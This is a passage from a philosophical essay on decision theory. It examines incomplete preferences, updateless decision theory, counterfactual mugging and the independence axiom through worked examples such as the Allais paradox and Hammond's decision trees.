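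The example doesn't show that the agent should complete its preferences. Three plans are still maximal, because neither one-sided plan is better or worse than accepting both exchanges. If the agent gave the first function a weight w and the second 1 − w, accepting both would have the highest weighted average for any w between 1/3 and 2/3. A larger w would favour accepting only after heads, and a smaller one accepting only after tails. So an agent can accept both exchanges without settling on one set of weights. The earlier result about weighted averages and convex sets implies only that each maximal plan has the highest weighted average for some weights.

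Refusing both exchanges isn't a money pump either. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent ends up with (1, 1) and does not prefer what the refused exchange would have given it. The loss appears only when the agent compares expected utilities before the toss.

If the same offer comes up repeatedly, though, the loss becomes almost certain. Suppose the utilities add up over 100 tosses. Refusing every time gives (100, 100), while accepting every time gives (150, 150) on average. Accepting leaves both totals above 100 if the number of heads is between 34 and 66, which has a probability of about 99.9%. So an agent that expects many such offers has a strong reason to plan ahead, even if it never decides how (3, 0) compares with (1, 1).

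For a single toss, someone could deny that the agent should prefer accepting both, because it would then prefer a gamble to the status quo without preferring either of the gamble's possible results to the status quo. That violates Negative Dominance, a principle Francis and Gustafsson reject. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) presents the conflict between Negative Dominance and gaps as an argument against incompleteness in value, although it acknowledges reasons to keep some gaps. One is that, for infinite outcomes, fairly weak assumptions imply that any ranking is either incomplete or has no finite description. So the coin example can support an argument for completeness, but only if we assume Negative Dominance, which the expected utilities in the table violate.

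Even a single agent with gaps can miss the gain if it chooses afresh after the toss. Refusing after heads is part of the acceptable plan to accept only after tails, and refusing after tails is part of the acceptable plan to accept only after heads. An agent that would refuse either way would never act against a preference when it chose, but it would be following the one plan it had reason to reject before the toss. To avoid this, it has to remember which plan it chose as well as which options it turned down.

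## Choosing one policy for all possible worlds

The committee with two vetoes did badly because its members voted after the coin had landed. Before the toss, both would have preferred a plan to accept either exchange. An updateless agent always plans this way. It picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, and keeps to it afterwards. Since it chooses only once, between policies, it's not obvious why it would also need to rank possible worlds.

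### Programs that stand for worlds

Wei Dai published the first version of updateless decision theory in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Dai treats the agent as a program, S, which receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns its decision as an output Y. Other programs can call S as a subroutine, and Y affects what each program that calls S with input X does next. It also affects programs that instead call a different subroutine that always gives the same outputs as S.

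Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that contains the agent. An agent that doesn't know which program its universe is has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, and so on. Each can run in several ways, depending on what S returns, and a complete record of one run is an execution history. The utility function U assigns a number to every list E = (E₁, E₂, …) that contains one history for each program. For each output Y it could give, the agent estimates the probability P_Y(E) of every such list, and it returns the output with the highest value of

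Σ P_Y(E)U(E).

A program corresponds to w in the earlier discussion of plans, and its execution history also includes the results of the agent's plan. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U reduces to a probability for each program and a utility function for its histories.

The agent never discards a program because of what it has observed. Dai points out that it can ignore any program that never calls S with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on the output, because that program runs the same way whatever the agent does. This often has the same effect as updating. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. Suppose the first ball was red. The agent's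 next answer affects its score only in the orders of drawing that begin with a red ball, and the second ball is red in 4/9 of these. The answer with the best average score is therefore 4/9, the probability an ordinary Bayesian would reach by conditioning on the first draw.

The two methods give different results only if an output given after one observation affects worlds where the agent observes something else. This can happen when another part of the world contains a copy of the agent or a prediction of what it would do.

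### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's original rule selects the output for each input separately, so the agent's choices for different inputs can be badly coordinated. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and asks the agent to choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

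Suppose the agent sees heads and assigns probability q to asking for $20 after tails. Asking for $20 is then worth 20q, and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q). If q is below 1/3, the agent asks for $10. It may reason the same way after tails, in which case it gets $10 whichever way the coin lands, although it could have had $20.

In 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent selects a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of both versions. In the revised one, M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the agent implements the mapping f. The agent calculates

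EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)U(E)

for every mapping it might implement, finds the best one, f\*, and returns f\*(X) on receiving input X. Nothing in the calculation depends on the input, and an agent that remembers f\* never has to calculate an expected utility again. In the coin example, asking for $20 after both results is worth 20, asking for $10 after both is worth 10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent always asks for $20.

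Fallenstein's ideal reasoner chooses in this way, making a one-time choice between complete tables of responses. No physical agent could do this by brute force. Just 20 possible inputs and two possible outputs give 1,048,576 tables. A contributor to the discussion of Dai's post suggested that the agent could avoid constructing the table by returning, on input X, the entry for X that its creator would have written with unlimited time and computing power.

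An updateless agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on what it has observed, according to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). If an agent sees a coin land heads and conditions on that before comparing policies, it gives the worlds with tails a probability of zero, so what a policy does in those worlds no longer affects its choice. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), agents that select policies outperform agents that condition on their observations whenever the two differ. An agent that selects policies can act exactly as if it had conditioned, and it can also follow policies that a conditioning agent can't imitate.

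### Events the agent never chooses between

One argument against completeness, from online discussions of the theory, relies on this. According to the argument, if the utility function is defined over possible worlds, there is no point in assuming that an agent can compare events it won't be choosing between. An updateless agent decides what it will do after heads and after tails, but it doesn't choose between seeing heads and seeing tails. Its options also don't change which worlds are in the collection, only features that make those worlds better or worse, such as how much money someone has in them.

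An objector in the same discussion asked whether there are any two events that an agent couldn't rank if it had to choose between them. There may be none, but an agent that had to choose between heads and tails would face a different problem, in which its policy affected how the coin landed. Even if it formed a preference on the spot, that wouldn't show that it already had one, or that it needs one for the problem it actually faces.

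The objector also suggested that the argument only separates what the agent can affect from what it can't, and that this separation follows from the utility axioms. It is true that comparisons between fixed worlds don't affect which policy an agent with complete preferences chooses, because adding a constant to every utility in one world changes the value of all policies equally. But this supports the argument against completeness, since an agent without these comparisons can choose equally well.

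Dai's formalism assumes completeness, since U assigns a number to every list of histories. Dai also considers an agent with preferences over every structure that exists mathematically. Such an agent would try to optimise all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. Nearly all of mathematics falls outside those parts, so very few of the comparisons U provides could ever affect the agent's output.

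### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case for updateless choice is counterfactual mugging, which involves a reliable predictor called Omega. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100 and Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. We assume for now that the prediction is always correct.

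| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay if asked | 0 | 10,100 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 |

An agent that values money linearly and gives the two worlds equal weight expects $5,050 from a policy of paying and $100 from a policy of refusing. An updateless agent therefore pays. The two most common decision theories recommend refusing. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes, and evidential decision theory by what one would expect on learning that the agent had taken it. Both use the agent's current beliefs, and after heads the agent believes there is no reward to win. *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency, because the same theories would have recommended agreeing to pay if the agent had been asked early enough. Causal decision theory recommends agreeing only before Omega scans the agent to make its prediction. After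 the scan, it recommends refusing even if nobody has seen the coin yet.

To choose between the two policies, the agent needs a rate of exchange between gains in the heads world and gains in the tails world. It doesn't have to decide which world is better. Let r be the value of a dollar in the tails world, measured in dollars in the heads world. This number combines the probability of each world with how much the agent cares about money there. Paying gives up $100 in the heads world and gains $10,000 in the tails world, which is worth 10,000r, so paying is better whenever r is above 0.01.

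The agent doesn't need a precise rate either. Suppose its preferences allow every rate from 0.2 to 5. If h and t are its balances after heads and after tails, its multi-utility representation contains the function h + rt for each r in this range, plus any constants we add for the separate worlds. All of these functions rank paying above refusing. The agent therefore prefers to pay, even though it has no view about which world is better and only a rough view about how to trade money between them.

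Paying can still be best when the predictor is fairly unreliable. Dai notes that paying is best if it makes a prediction of payment more likely by a large enough margin, m. Paying is better when 10,000rm is greater than 100. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability 0.8 for an agent that would pay and 0.3 for one that would refuse. The margin is 0.5, so the threshold for r rises to 0.02, still far below 0.2.

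### Which further comparisons the agent needs

If the margin falls to 0.01, the threshold rises to 1, which is inside the agent's range. Paying then ranks higher under some of its utility functions and refusing ranks higher under others, so both policies are maximal. An agent that will accept any maximal policy can pick either and carry it out. An agent that wants to rank one above the other has to make its preferences more complete, but only by deciding whether r is above or below 1. Completeness would also require it to compare r with every other threshold, including those of offers it will never receive.

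Comparisons between worlds matter more when the agent's policy affects which of them is likely. *Updateless Decision Theory* has an example about threats. Someone threatens to hunt down and beat up anyone who steals from her. Once a theft has happened, carrying out the threat only costs her more. But thieves may avoid people who carry out their threats, and then she rarely has to pay the cost. Suppose the probability of a theft is 0.1 if her policy is to retaliate and 0.6 if it is to let the theft go. Retaliating costs her 5 units of utility, and an unpunished theft leaves her d units worse off than no theft at all. Her expected loss is

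- 0.1(d + 5) if she would retaliate;
- 0.6d if she would not.

Retaliation is the better policy if d is greater than 1. Since d measures how much better the world without a theft is than the world with one, she can't settle on a policy without comparing the two worlds. But a rough comparison may be enough. If her utility functions all put d between 3 and 10, retaliation is the better policy according to all of them.

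In some problems, an updateless agent can choose what it will observe by choosing its policy. *Coherent Care*, a recent essay in defence of updateless choice, discusses a problem with two transparent boxes. The small one is always full of money. Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large box full. An agent whose policy is to leave the small box sees a full large box, and an agent whose policy is to take both sees an empty one. If the boxes held a painting and a rare book that the agent couldn't rank, it would have no preference between the policies either.

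A defender of the argument against completeness could reply that both observations belong to the same program, which runs differently under different policies, so the collection of worlds is still fixed. That is correct in Dai's sense of a world. But a possible world in the ordinary sense includes the run as well as the program, and the agent constantly chooses between runs, so it needs to compare them. It doesn't need to rank one program against another when its policy doesn't affect which of them is actual.

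Policies can also determine who exists. *Anthropic Decision Theory* considers situations with identical copies of an agent, where it is hard to say what probability the agent should assign to being a particular copy. Two assumptions about these probabilities, self-sampling and self-indication, give different answers to standard problems, although agents that use different assumptions can make the same decisions. *Anthropic Decision Theory* looks for the right decision without settling the probabilities. This resembles the use of r in counterfactual mugging, where the agent needed only a combined weight for each world, not a separate probability.

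Choosing one policy for all the copies avoids the question of which copy one is, but it doesn't settle how to compare populations. Suppose one policy leads to a single person with a welfare of 10, and another leads to two people who each have a welfare of 6. The second population has the higher total, 12, but the first has the higher average. If the agent's set of utility functions includes both the total and the average, both policies are maximal. No fact about probabilities can rank one above the other, because each policy leads to its population for certain.

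### When the worlds themselves are unclear

Omega could replace the coin with a mathematical fact. Suppose it asks for $100 if some remote digit of π is even, and pays $10,000 if the digit is odd and Omega predicts that the agent would have paid if it were even. Before calculating the digit, the agent might treat even and odd as equally likely, and the problem looks like the original. But if the digit is 8, no complete and consistent description of everything contains an odd digit in that place, so the world in which the agent would have received $10,000 is not a possible world.

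If the agent's collection contains only possible worlds, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. If it also includes impossible worlds, the agent needs an exchange rate between money in possible worlds and money in impossible ones. A complete ranking of all possible worlds wouldn't supply that rate. The agent would need a complete ranking of a larger set of worlds, and there is no settled account of what that set contains.

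Dai calls uncertainty about mathematics an open problem and relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate how each output would affect the programs. The difficulty arises even without Omega. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that the agent needs probabilities for what happens in every world, and that these depend partly on its own actions, which it is still trying to work out.

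A participant in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* tries to turn the mathematical version back into an ordinary one. Checking the digit takes many steps, and nobody can hold all of them in mind at once. When Omega asks for money because the digit is even, the agent might therefore be a version of itself that has made a mistake, and the digit might be odd. Paying would then benefit the agent in the real world. The participant concedes that this may fail for a mind large enough to survey the whole calculation. The argument also gives the odd digit less weight as the agent becomes more reliable, so even the $10,000 reward may eventually be too small to justify paying.

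*Doubts about Updatelessness* applies this kind of problem to a universal inductor and questions whether full updatelessness is achievable. A universal inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without being given any theorems, and revises them in successive stages as it computes. Whoever builds an updateless agent on such an algorithm has to pick the stage whose probabilities the agent will use to judge its policies. Paying may be the best policy under an early stage's probabilities, and refusing the best under a later stage's. An agent that regards several stages as equally good starting points will have gaps in its preferences between policies, and these gaps come from its prior rather than its values.

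### One utility function, found afterwards

Suppose the policy has to cover many possible offers, each equally likely. Omega predicts perfectly and always asks for $100 after heads, but the reward after tails ranges from $10 to $1,000. The agent's rates again run from 0.2 to 5, so paying is better under all its utility functions when the reward is above $500, and refusing is better under all of them when it is below $20. Between $20 and $500, the better choice depends on which utility function is used.

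An agent that considered each offer on its own might pay for a $50 reward and refuse to pay for a $200 one. A policy that does both isn't maximal, because paying for the $200 reward instead of the $50 one would cost the same after heads and bring in $150 more after tails, which is better at every rate. Every maximal policy therefore has a cutoff somewhere from $20 to $500 and pays only for rewards above it. If the agent chooses a cutoff of $125, it will behave exactly like an agent with a single rate of 0.8.

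The utility functions for the two extreme rates are enough to represent this agent's preferences. If the agent can also randomise between its policies, the earlier theorem about convex sets applies, and we can describe any maximal choice afterwards as maximising a single weighted utility function. Without randomisation, such a function may not exist, as with the option that scored (0.4, 0.4) on two utility functions.

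Where the description does work, one could conclude either that completeness is unnecessary or that the agent satisfies it after all. A commenter on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* distinguishes the claim that a complete ordering can represent an agent's behaviour from the claim that an agent should have complete preferences while comparing its options. The first doesn't imply the second, and only the second could guide a decision. In the example with many offers, the rate of 0.8 came from the cutoff, so it can't have been the agent's reason for choosing that cutoff.

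Completeness places almost no constraint on the behaviour of an agent that makes one choice from a convex set. Any maximal policy satisfies it, and usually many different utility functions fit that policy. For example, an agent that pays in the original counterfactual mugging could have any rate above 0.01. An observer could learn more only by seeing the agent choose from other sets of policies, which never happens if it really makes only one choice. Completeness is a substantial claim about the agent's attitudes, but the agent can find a maximal policy without it.

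The agent could adopt the rate of 0.8 from the start, since it will act that way in any case. This would be harmless, but it would help only if the agent's table were incomplete, as any real agent's is. When a real agent meets an offer that its policy didn't cover, it could use the rate to extend the policy consistently. It could get much of the same benefit by remembering its cutoff, as long as the new offer resembles the old ones.

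### Paying for worlds that are not actual

The main objection to updateless choice is that it makes an agent accept losses for the sake of benefits in worlds it knows are not actual. In counterfactual mugging, the agent gives Omega $100 after seeing the coin land heads, even though only Omega gains from the payment.

The agent loses far more in a case called Bomb, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents as a problem for functional decision theory. That theory combines updatelessness with a different account of what a decision affects. In Bomb, an agent must take one of two boxes. Omega puts a bomb in the left box if it predicts that the agent will take the right one, and it errs about once in a trillion trillion predictions. Taking the right box means some tedious cleaning. The agent sees a bomb in the left box, but functional decision theory still recommends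 taking that box and burning to death.

The recommendation makes sense when judged before the prediction. An agent that would take the left box even on seeing a bomb will almost certainly find no bomb there and avoid the cleaning. Its chance of burning is one in a trillion trillion, while an agent with the opposite policy is almost certain to have to clean. Unless burning is about a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning, the first policy has the higher expected utility. An agent that violates continuity, and will accept any amount of cleaning to avoid the smallest chance of burning, would reject that policy even before the prediction. Supporters sometimes add that the agent should imagine its choice as also affecting the nearly a trillion trillion other versions of itself for whom Omega was right. This may not console an agent that can see the bomb, since it will still burn if it takes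 the left box.

Critics accept that some dispositions lead to better outcomes than others, but deny that this makes the resulting acts rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the view with a problem in which taking both of two boxes guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, because a predictor has rewarded them for taking only one, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. The critics hold that those who took both still chose rationally, given what was already in the boxes when they chose.

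*Coherent Care* rejects the view that the two sides are answering different questions, one about the best policy and the other about the best action. It attributes a version of this view to Will MacAskill, who holds that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right action even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. The essay treats a decision problem as a setting where we can insert a decision procedure and see what results, including what other parts of the world do because they have predicted the procedure. If we judge procedures by their average results over the whole problem, the one that pays Omega is better than the one that refuses, and no separate question about the action remains. *Coherent Care* also holds that an agent is centrally a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose, so a theory that judges each decision alone leaves out part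 of what makes something an agent.

This reply is convincing for someone designing an agent, since a designer wants good results on average and doesn't yet know how the coin will land. It is less convincing for someone who first thinks about Omega when the coin has already landed heads and the request arrives. She can agree that it would have been better to be someone who pays, and still ask why she should become one now. The reply also has a drawback, which *Coherent Care* acknowledges. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's present state of mind, and causal decision theory needs that plus information about causes. An updateless agent also needs a prior, which the problem doesn't supply.

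In some cases the agent may not know whether the other world is actual. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent and showing it heads, an agent that sees heads could be the copy. Suppose it gives this a probability of q and cares about the original's money. Paying gains $10,000 with probability q and loses $100 otherwise, so it is worthwhile if q is more than 1/101. An agent could accept this reasoning and still update on everything it observes. But the reasoning doesn't apply if Omega predicts without running anything that could wonder whether it is the copy.

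The dispute is about the rate of exchange, r. An agent that updates on heads gives no weight to money in the tails world, so its r falls to 0, below the threshold of 0.01. An updateless agent keeps the rate it had before the toss. If an agent has not settled whether the tails world should still count, its rates might range from 0 to 1, and then both paying and refusing are maximal.

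## The independence axiom when a whole plan is chosen in advance

An updateless agent that sees heads and pays Omega does so because of what happens after tails. The usual defence of the independence axiom excludes such reasons. Samuelson argued that because heads and tails are mutually exclusive, the prizes offered for tails should not affect which prize one prefers for heads. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) quote this argument and John Broome's question of how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

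Fallenstein illustrates the idea with a bet that Omega offers you on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet still earns $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has left, in which case it cancels the game and sends you a book. If Omega is still there, heads is the better bet, and if it has left, your bet makes no difference. So you should bet on heads, and you can work this out without knowing how much you would like the book.

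### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people give weight to the part that two lotteries share. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, each lottery pays according to which of 100 tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L₁ | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L₂ | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L₃ | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
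| L₄ | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to prefer L₂ to L₁, and L₃ to L₄. One explanation is regret. Someone who takes L₁ and wins nothing has given up a certain £2,400, while someone who takes L₃ and wins nothing would probably have won nothing with L₄ either.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let £0 have utility 0, £2,400 utility 1 and £2,500 utility v. Preferring L₂ to L₁ requires

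1 > 0.33v + 0.66,

so v must be less than 34/33. Preferring L₃ to L₄ requires 0.33v > 0.34, so v must be greater than 34/33.

The table shows where independence fails. L₁ and L₂ pay the same on tickets 35–100, and so do L₃ and L₄. On the other tickets, L₁ is identical to L₃, and L₂ is identical to L₄. The two choices therefore differ only in what both options pay on tickets 35–100. In each choice, the riskier lottery pays £9 more on average. The person has a definite preference within each pair, so there is no gap in these preferences.

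### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) defends independence by considering choices that unfold in stages. A decision tree is a diagram in which some branch points are choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in a consequence. Hammond asks how an agent would behave in every such tree and imposes two requirements:

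- **Consistency in subtrees.** In the part of a tree that remains, the agent behaves as it would if that part were the whole tree.
- **Independence of structure.** If two trees make the same consequences available, the agent's choices lead to the same consequences in both.

Let p, q and r be any lotteries, and let α be a probability. In one tree, the agent has probability α of reaching a choice between p and q, and otherwise gets r. Consistency in subtrees implies that an agent that reaches this choice will choose as if it had faced only p and q from the start. In another tree, the agent chooses at the start between αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. The two trees make the same lotteries available, so the agent must end up with the same one in both. It therefore chooses p over q exactly when it chooses αp + (1 − α)r over αq + (1 − α)r, as independence requires.

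Someone with Allais's preferences can't meet both requirements. Suppose that if one of tickets 1–34 comes up, she chooses between a certain £2,400 and a gamble with a 33/34 chance of £2,500. The rest of the tree is then the same whatever tickets 35–100 would have paid, so consistency in subtrees requires her to make the same choice. But she has to take the certain sum to get L₂ instead of L₁, and she has to gamble to get L₃ instead of L₄.

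Hammond's requirements also imply that the agent's behaviour reveals a preference ordering, and an agent that meets them and behaves continuously must maximise expected utility. The ordering is complete only in the "revealed preference" sense, so it doesn't show that the agent has a view about every pair of options. Consistency in subtrees also rules out in advance any agent that uses its memory of earlier options to avoid losses, as Thornley's and Petersen's agents do.

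### Keeping to the plan

Violating independence can lose a person money. Suppose the person with Allais's preferences would choose the certain £2,400 over the gamble if offered only those two. She starts with L₄, which pays £2,400 if one of tickets 1–34 comes up and nothing otherwise. Since she prefers L₃, she pays £1 before the draw to replace the £2,400 with the gamble. If one of tickets 1–34 then comes up, she pays another £1 to change back. Whichever ticket comes up, she has less than L₄ would have given her.

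She could avoid these payments by predicting that she will change her mind. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, originally said that agents that plan around their future choices in this way are immune to money pumps. Thornley objected, and the post now includes a correction. An agent that knows it will take the certain sum later might pay £1 now to have someone commit it to the gamble. It then has L₃ less £1, when it could have had L₃ for free by waiting and choosing the gamble itself.

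Another way out is to give up consistency in subtrees. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent compares plans for the whole tree, picks the best and carries it out without reconsidering. A resolute agent that planned to gamble refuses to pay for the change back. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that people who violate independence should not treat the rest of a tree as a fresh problem, because the risks they have already run still matter to them. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* describes consequentialism in decision theory as the assumption that a person evaluates an act solely by its possible consequences. Machina and McClennen both reject this assumption, because their agents also consider consequences that are no longer possible.

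Hammond's derivation is valid, but it shows only that his requirements together imply independence, not that every agent that violates independence can be exploited.

Resolute choice has its own difficulty, which Thornley takes from Gustafsson. If the agent still prefers the certain sum when the time comes to gamble, it acts against its own preference, and if it has come to prefer the gamble, it has replaced the preferences it was supposed to be defending. The reply in the 2026 post is that the agent's preference was always about the whole course of events and never changes. This is consistent, but it means that after the same ticket is drawn, the agent prefers the gamble if tickets 35–100 would have paid nothing and the certain sum if they would have paid £2,400. Anyone who agrees with Samuelson will find that as hard to accept as the original violation of independence.

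A plan can protect both agents that violate independence and agents with preferential gaps from losses. But an agent that violates independence may have to act against its preferences to carry out the plan, while an agent with preferential gaps that follows Thornley's or Petersen's rule never has to.

Updateless agents give up consistency in subtrees as well. After heads in counterfactual mugging, the only remaining choice is between keeping $100 and losing it. An agent facing only that choice would keep the money, but an updateless agent in the mugging pays. Hammond's derivation therefore doesn't apply to updateless agents, though they can still satisfy independence. For example, if an agent ranks policies by their average balance, mixing two policies with the same third policy never changes their order.

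### One car and two children

Dai's utility function in *Towards a New Decision Theory* splits into a probability and a utility function for each world when the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another. With two worlds and histories E₁ and E₂, the value of a policy is then

P₁u₁(E₁) + P₂u₂(E₂).

Otherwise the agent needs a utility function U(E₁, E₂) for the whole list, and U may not break up into a sum.

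A parent has one car to give to one of her two children. She decides in advance which child gets it if a fair coin lands heads and which gets it if the coin lands tails, and she gives the two possible worlds equal weight. She doesn't mind which child gets the car, but she wants each child to get it in one of the worlds.

| Heads | Tails | Utility of the pair |
|---|---|---:|
| Older child | Older child | 0 |
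| Older child | Younger child | 1 |
| Younger child | Older child | 1 |
| Younger child | Younger child | 0 |

No pair of utility functions, one for each world, can represent these preferences. She prefers plans that give the car after tails to the child who doesn't get it after heads. A utility function for the tails world alone would therefore have to rank the older child getting the car both above and below the younger child getting it. Changing the probabilities of the worlds wouldn't remove this contradiction.

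Suppose the outcomes are single worlds, "the older child gets the car" and "the younger child gets the car". The parent considers them equally good, so independence requires her to find an even chance of each as good as either. But she prefers the even chance, which violates the axiom.

Now suppose the outcome is the pair of worlds. Each policy in the table leads to one pair for certain, and U ranks lotteries over pairs by their expected utility, so independence holds. We have changed only what counts as an outcome, not the parent's attitudes.

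Independence still restricts her preferences between lotteries over pairs. Suppose she lets a remote digit of π, which she doesn't know, decide who gets the car: the older child if it is even, the younger if it is odd. The digit is the same in both worlds, so the same child gets the car in both, and she faces an even chance of two pairs that each have utility 0. By independence, using the digit is no better than picking a child, although tossing the coin is better. If she thinks the digit is as fair as the coin, and so prefers using it to picking a child, she violates independence even when the outcomes are pairs.

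If every outcome is a list that includes both worlds, completeness also doesn't require a comparison between them, because no outcome contains one world without the other. When Alice planned Bob's bonus, she didn't need to compare the world with the e-mail to the world without it. The parent can rank every lottery over the four pairs without having any view about whether she would rather the coin landed heads.

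Treating whole lists as outcomes may leave far more outcomes to rank. With 20 worlds and two possible results in each, a separate utility function for each world requires 40 numbers in total, while a utility function on lists may require more than a million. A simple rule, such as counting how often each child gets the car, can generate all of those numbers. An agent whose attitudes follow no such rule is likely to have incomplete preferences.

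### Copies of one agent

Dai noticed the problem with independence before developing updateless decision theory. Dai's *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) concerns uncertainty about where one is in the world, rather than what the world is like. In its example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works, so you press C.

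Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works and you have no idea which. Your copy reasons as you do, so if you press A, you both get vaccine A, and there is an even chance that neither of you is protected. If you press C, one of you is certain to be protected. But for you individually, C gives an even chance of receiving either vaccine. You have no reason to prefer one vaccine to the other, so independence seems to imply that C is no better than A.

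Dai thinks the problem is that "I receive vaccine A" has no utility by itself, because its value depends on what the copy receives. If we describe the consequences for both the original and the copy, pressing A leads to "both receive vaccine A" wherever you are, and the probability that you are the original doesn't affect the decision.

According to Dai, Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the comments that the same problem arises with ordinary uncertainty. In the discussion's example, a fair coin determines which of two agents will exist. Each can produce either a small amount of what it values, say 1 unit, or a larger amount of what the other values, say 3 units. Before the toss, the expected amount of what each agent values is 0.5 units if each serves itself and 1.5 if each serves the other, so both would have agreed in advance to serve each other.

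The agreement is better by both sets of values on an ordinary average over the two worlds, so this example supports choosing whole policies but gives no reason to reject independence. By contrast, the parent's preferences about the car don't fit any such average.

### The case for giving up the axiom

*On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from his other postulates until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found consistent geometries without it. The post argues that Allais's preferences are rational because people should evaluate their total exposure to risk. If the shared part of two gambles pays a large sum, it protects people from a bad outcome, so they can take more risk with the rest. A commenter replied that people do the opposite, choosing the safer option when the shared part (tickets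 35–100) pays £2,400 and the riskier one when it pays nothing.

The post's main model is ergodicity economics, an approach associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the growth rate of its wealth over time. If gains and losses multiply the agent's wealth, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, and if they add to it, this means maximising expected wealth. The author concludes that the agent's ranking of two gambles can depend on the process they share, contrary to independence. One critic argued that an agent with a fixed logarithmic utility function would act the same way and satisfy the axiom. The author answered that this agent would still be risk-averse when gains are additive, while the growth maximiser would not.

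Another critic thought completeness was the axiom at risk, since no single transformation of wealth suits both additive and multiplicative gambles. The author would apply a different transformation to each. But additive growth is measured in pounds per round and multiplicative growth as a percentage per round, so the agent still needs a way to compare them.

Dai commented under the post that updateless decision theory came partly from asking what happens without independence. The 2009 theory still maximises expected utility when the agent is uncertain about mathematics. *Towards a New Decision Theory* calls this a temporary placeholder, and Dai wrote in 2026 that the problem was, as far as he knew, still open. The parent who uses a digit of π faces this kind of uncertainty. Dai's theory therefore allows preferences that link worlds, but it leaves open whether independence holds for lotteries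 over lists of worlds.

In a December 2022 answer to *Why the Focus on Expected Utility Maximisers*, Scott Garrabrant calls the concept of expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for utility assumes or implies that after an observation you stop caring about the worlds where the observation came out differently. He argues that agents that would endorse their own way of deciding are updateless and keep caring about those worlds.

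In Garrabrant's example, a married couple is deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston, and because his preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that he will get a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and she would like about as much as Boston. They plan to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan as a whole already gives him so much of what he wants.

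Multiplying the couple's expected utilities gives this pattern. Suppose these are their utilities.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wife | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Husband | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Without California, Boston scores 1 × 3 = 3 and Atlanta scores 2 × 1 = 2. If the couple has an 80% chance of moving to California and will otherwise move to Atlanta, the wife's expected utility is 1.2 and the husband's is 8.2, for a product of 9.84. If they will otherwise move to Boston, their expected utilities are 1 and 8.6, for a product of 8.6. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's ranking of the two cities.

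If the job falls through, someone could offer to let them move to Boston for a penny. They would refuse because they still consider the worlds where the husband got the job, so nobody can exploit them. The husband might reasonably complain that he is living in Atlanta because of good luck he never had. He can agree that the plan was fair when they made it, just as a committee member who loses a coin toss can agree that the toss was fair, and still ask why the plan binds him now.

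Garrabrant's diagnosis fits Hammond's argument, since consistency in subtrees makes an agent ignore whatever would have happened on the branches it didn't take. The diagnosis doesn't fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which involves no observations. It also doesn't show that updateless agents must violate independence. The couple satisfy the axiom if we treat "California with the job, Atlanta without" as a single outcome with a utility of 9.84. But updatelessness does remove a reason for applying the axiom to one world at a time.

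### Describing the other worlds within one outcome

Fallenstein would keep single worlds as outcomes and describe them more fully. A parent may think it better for the younger child to win the car in a coin toss than to be given it by the parent. Under the fuller description these are different outcomes, so this preference doesn't violate independence.

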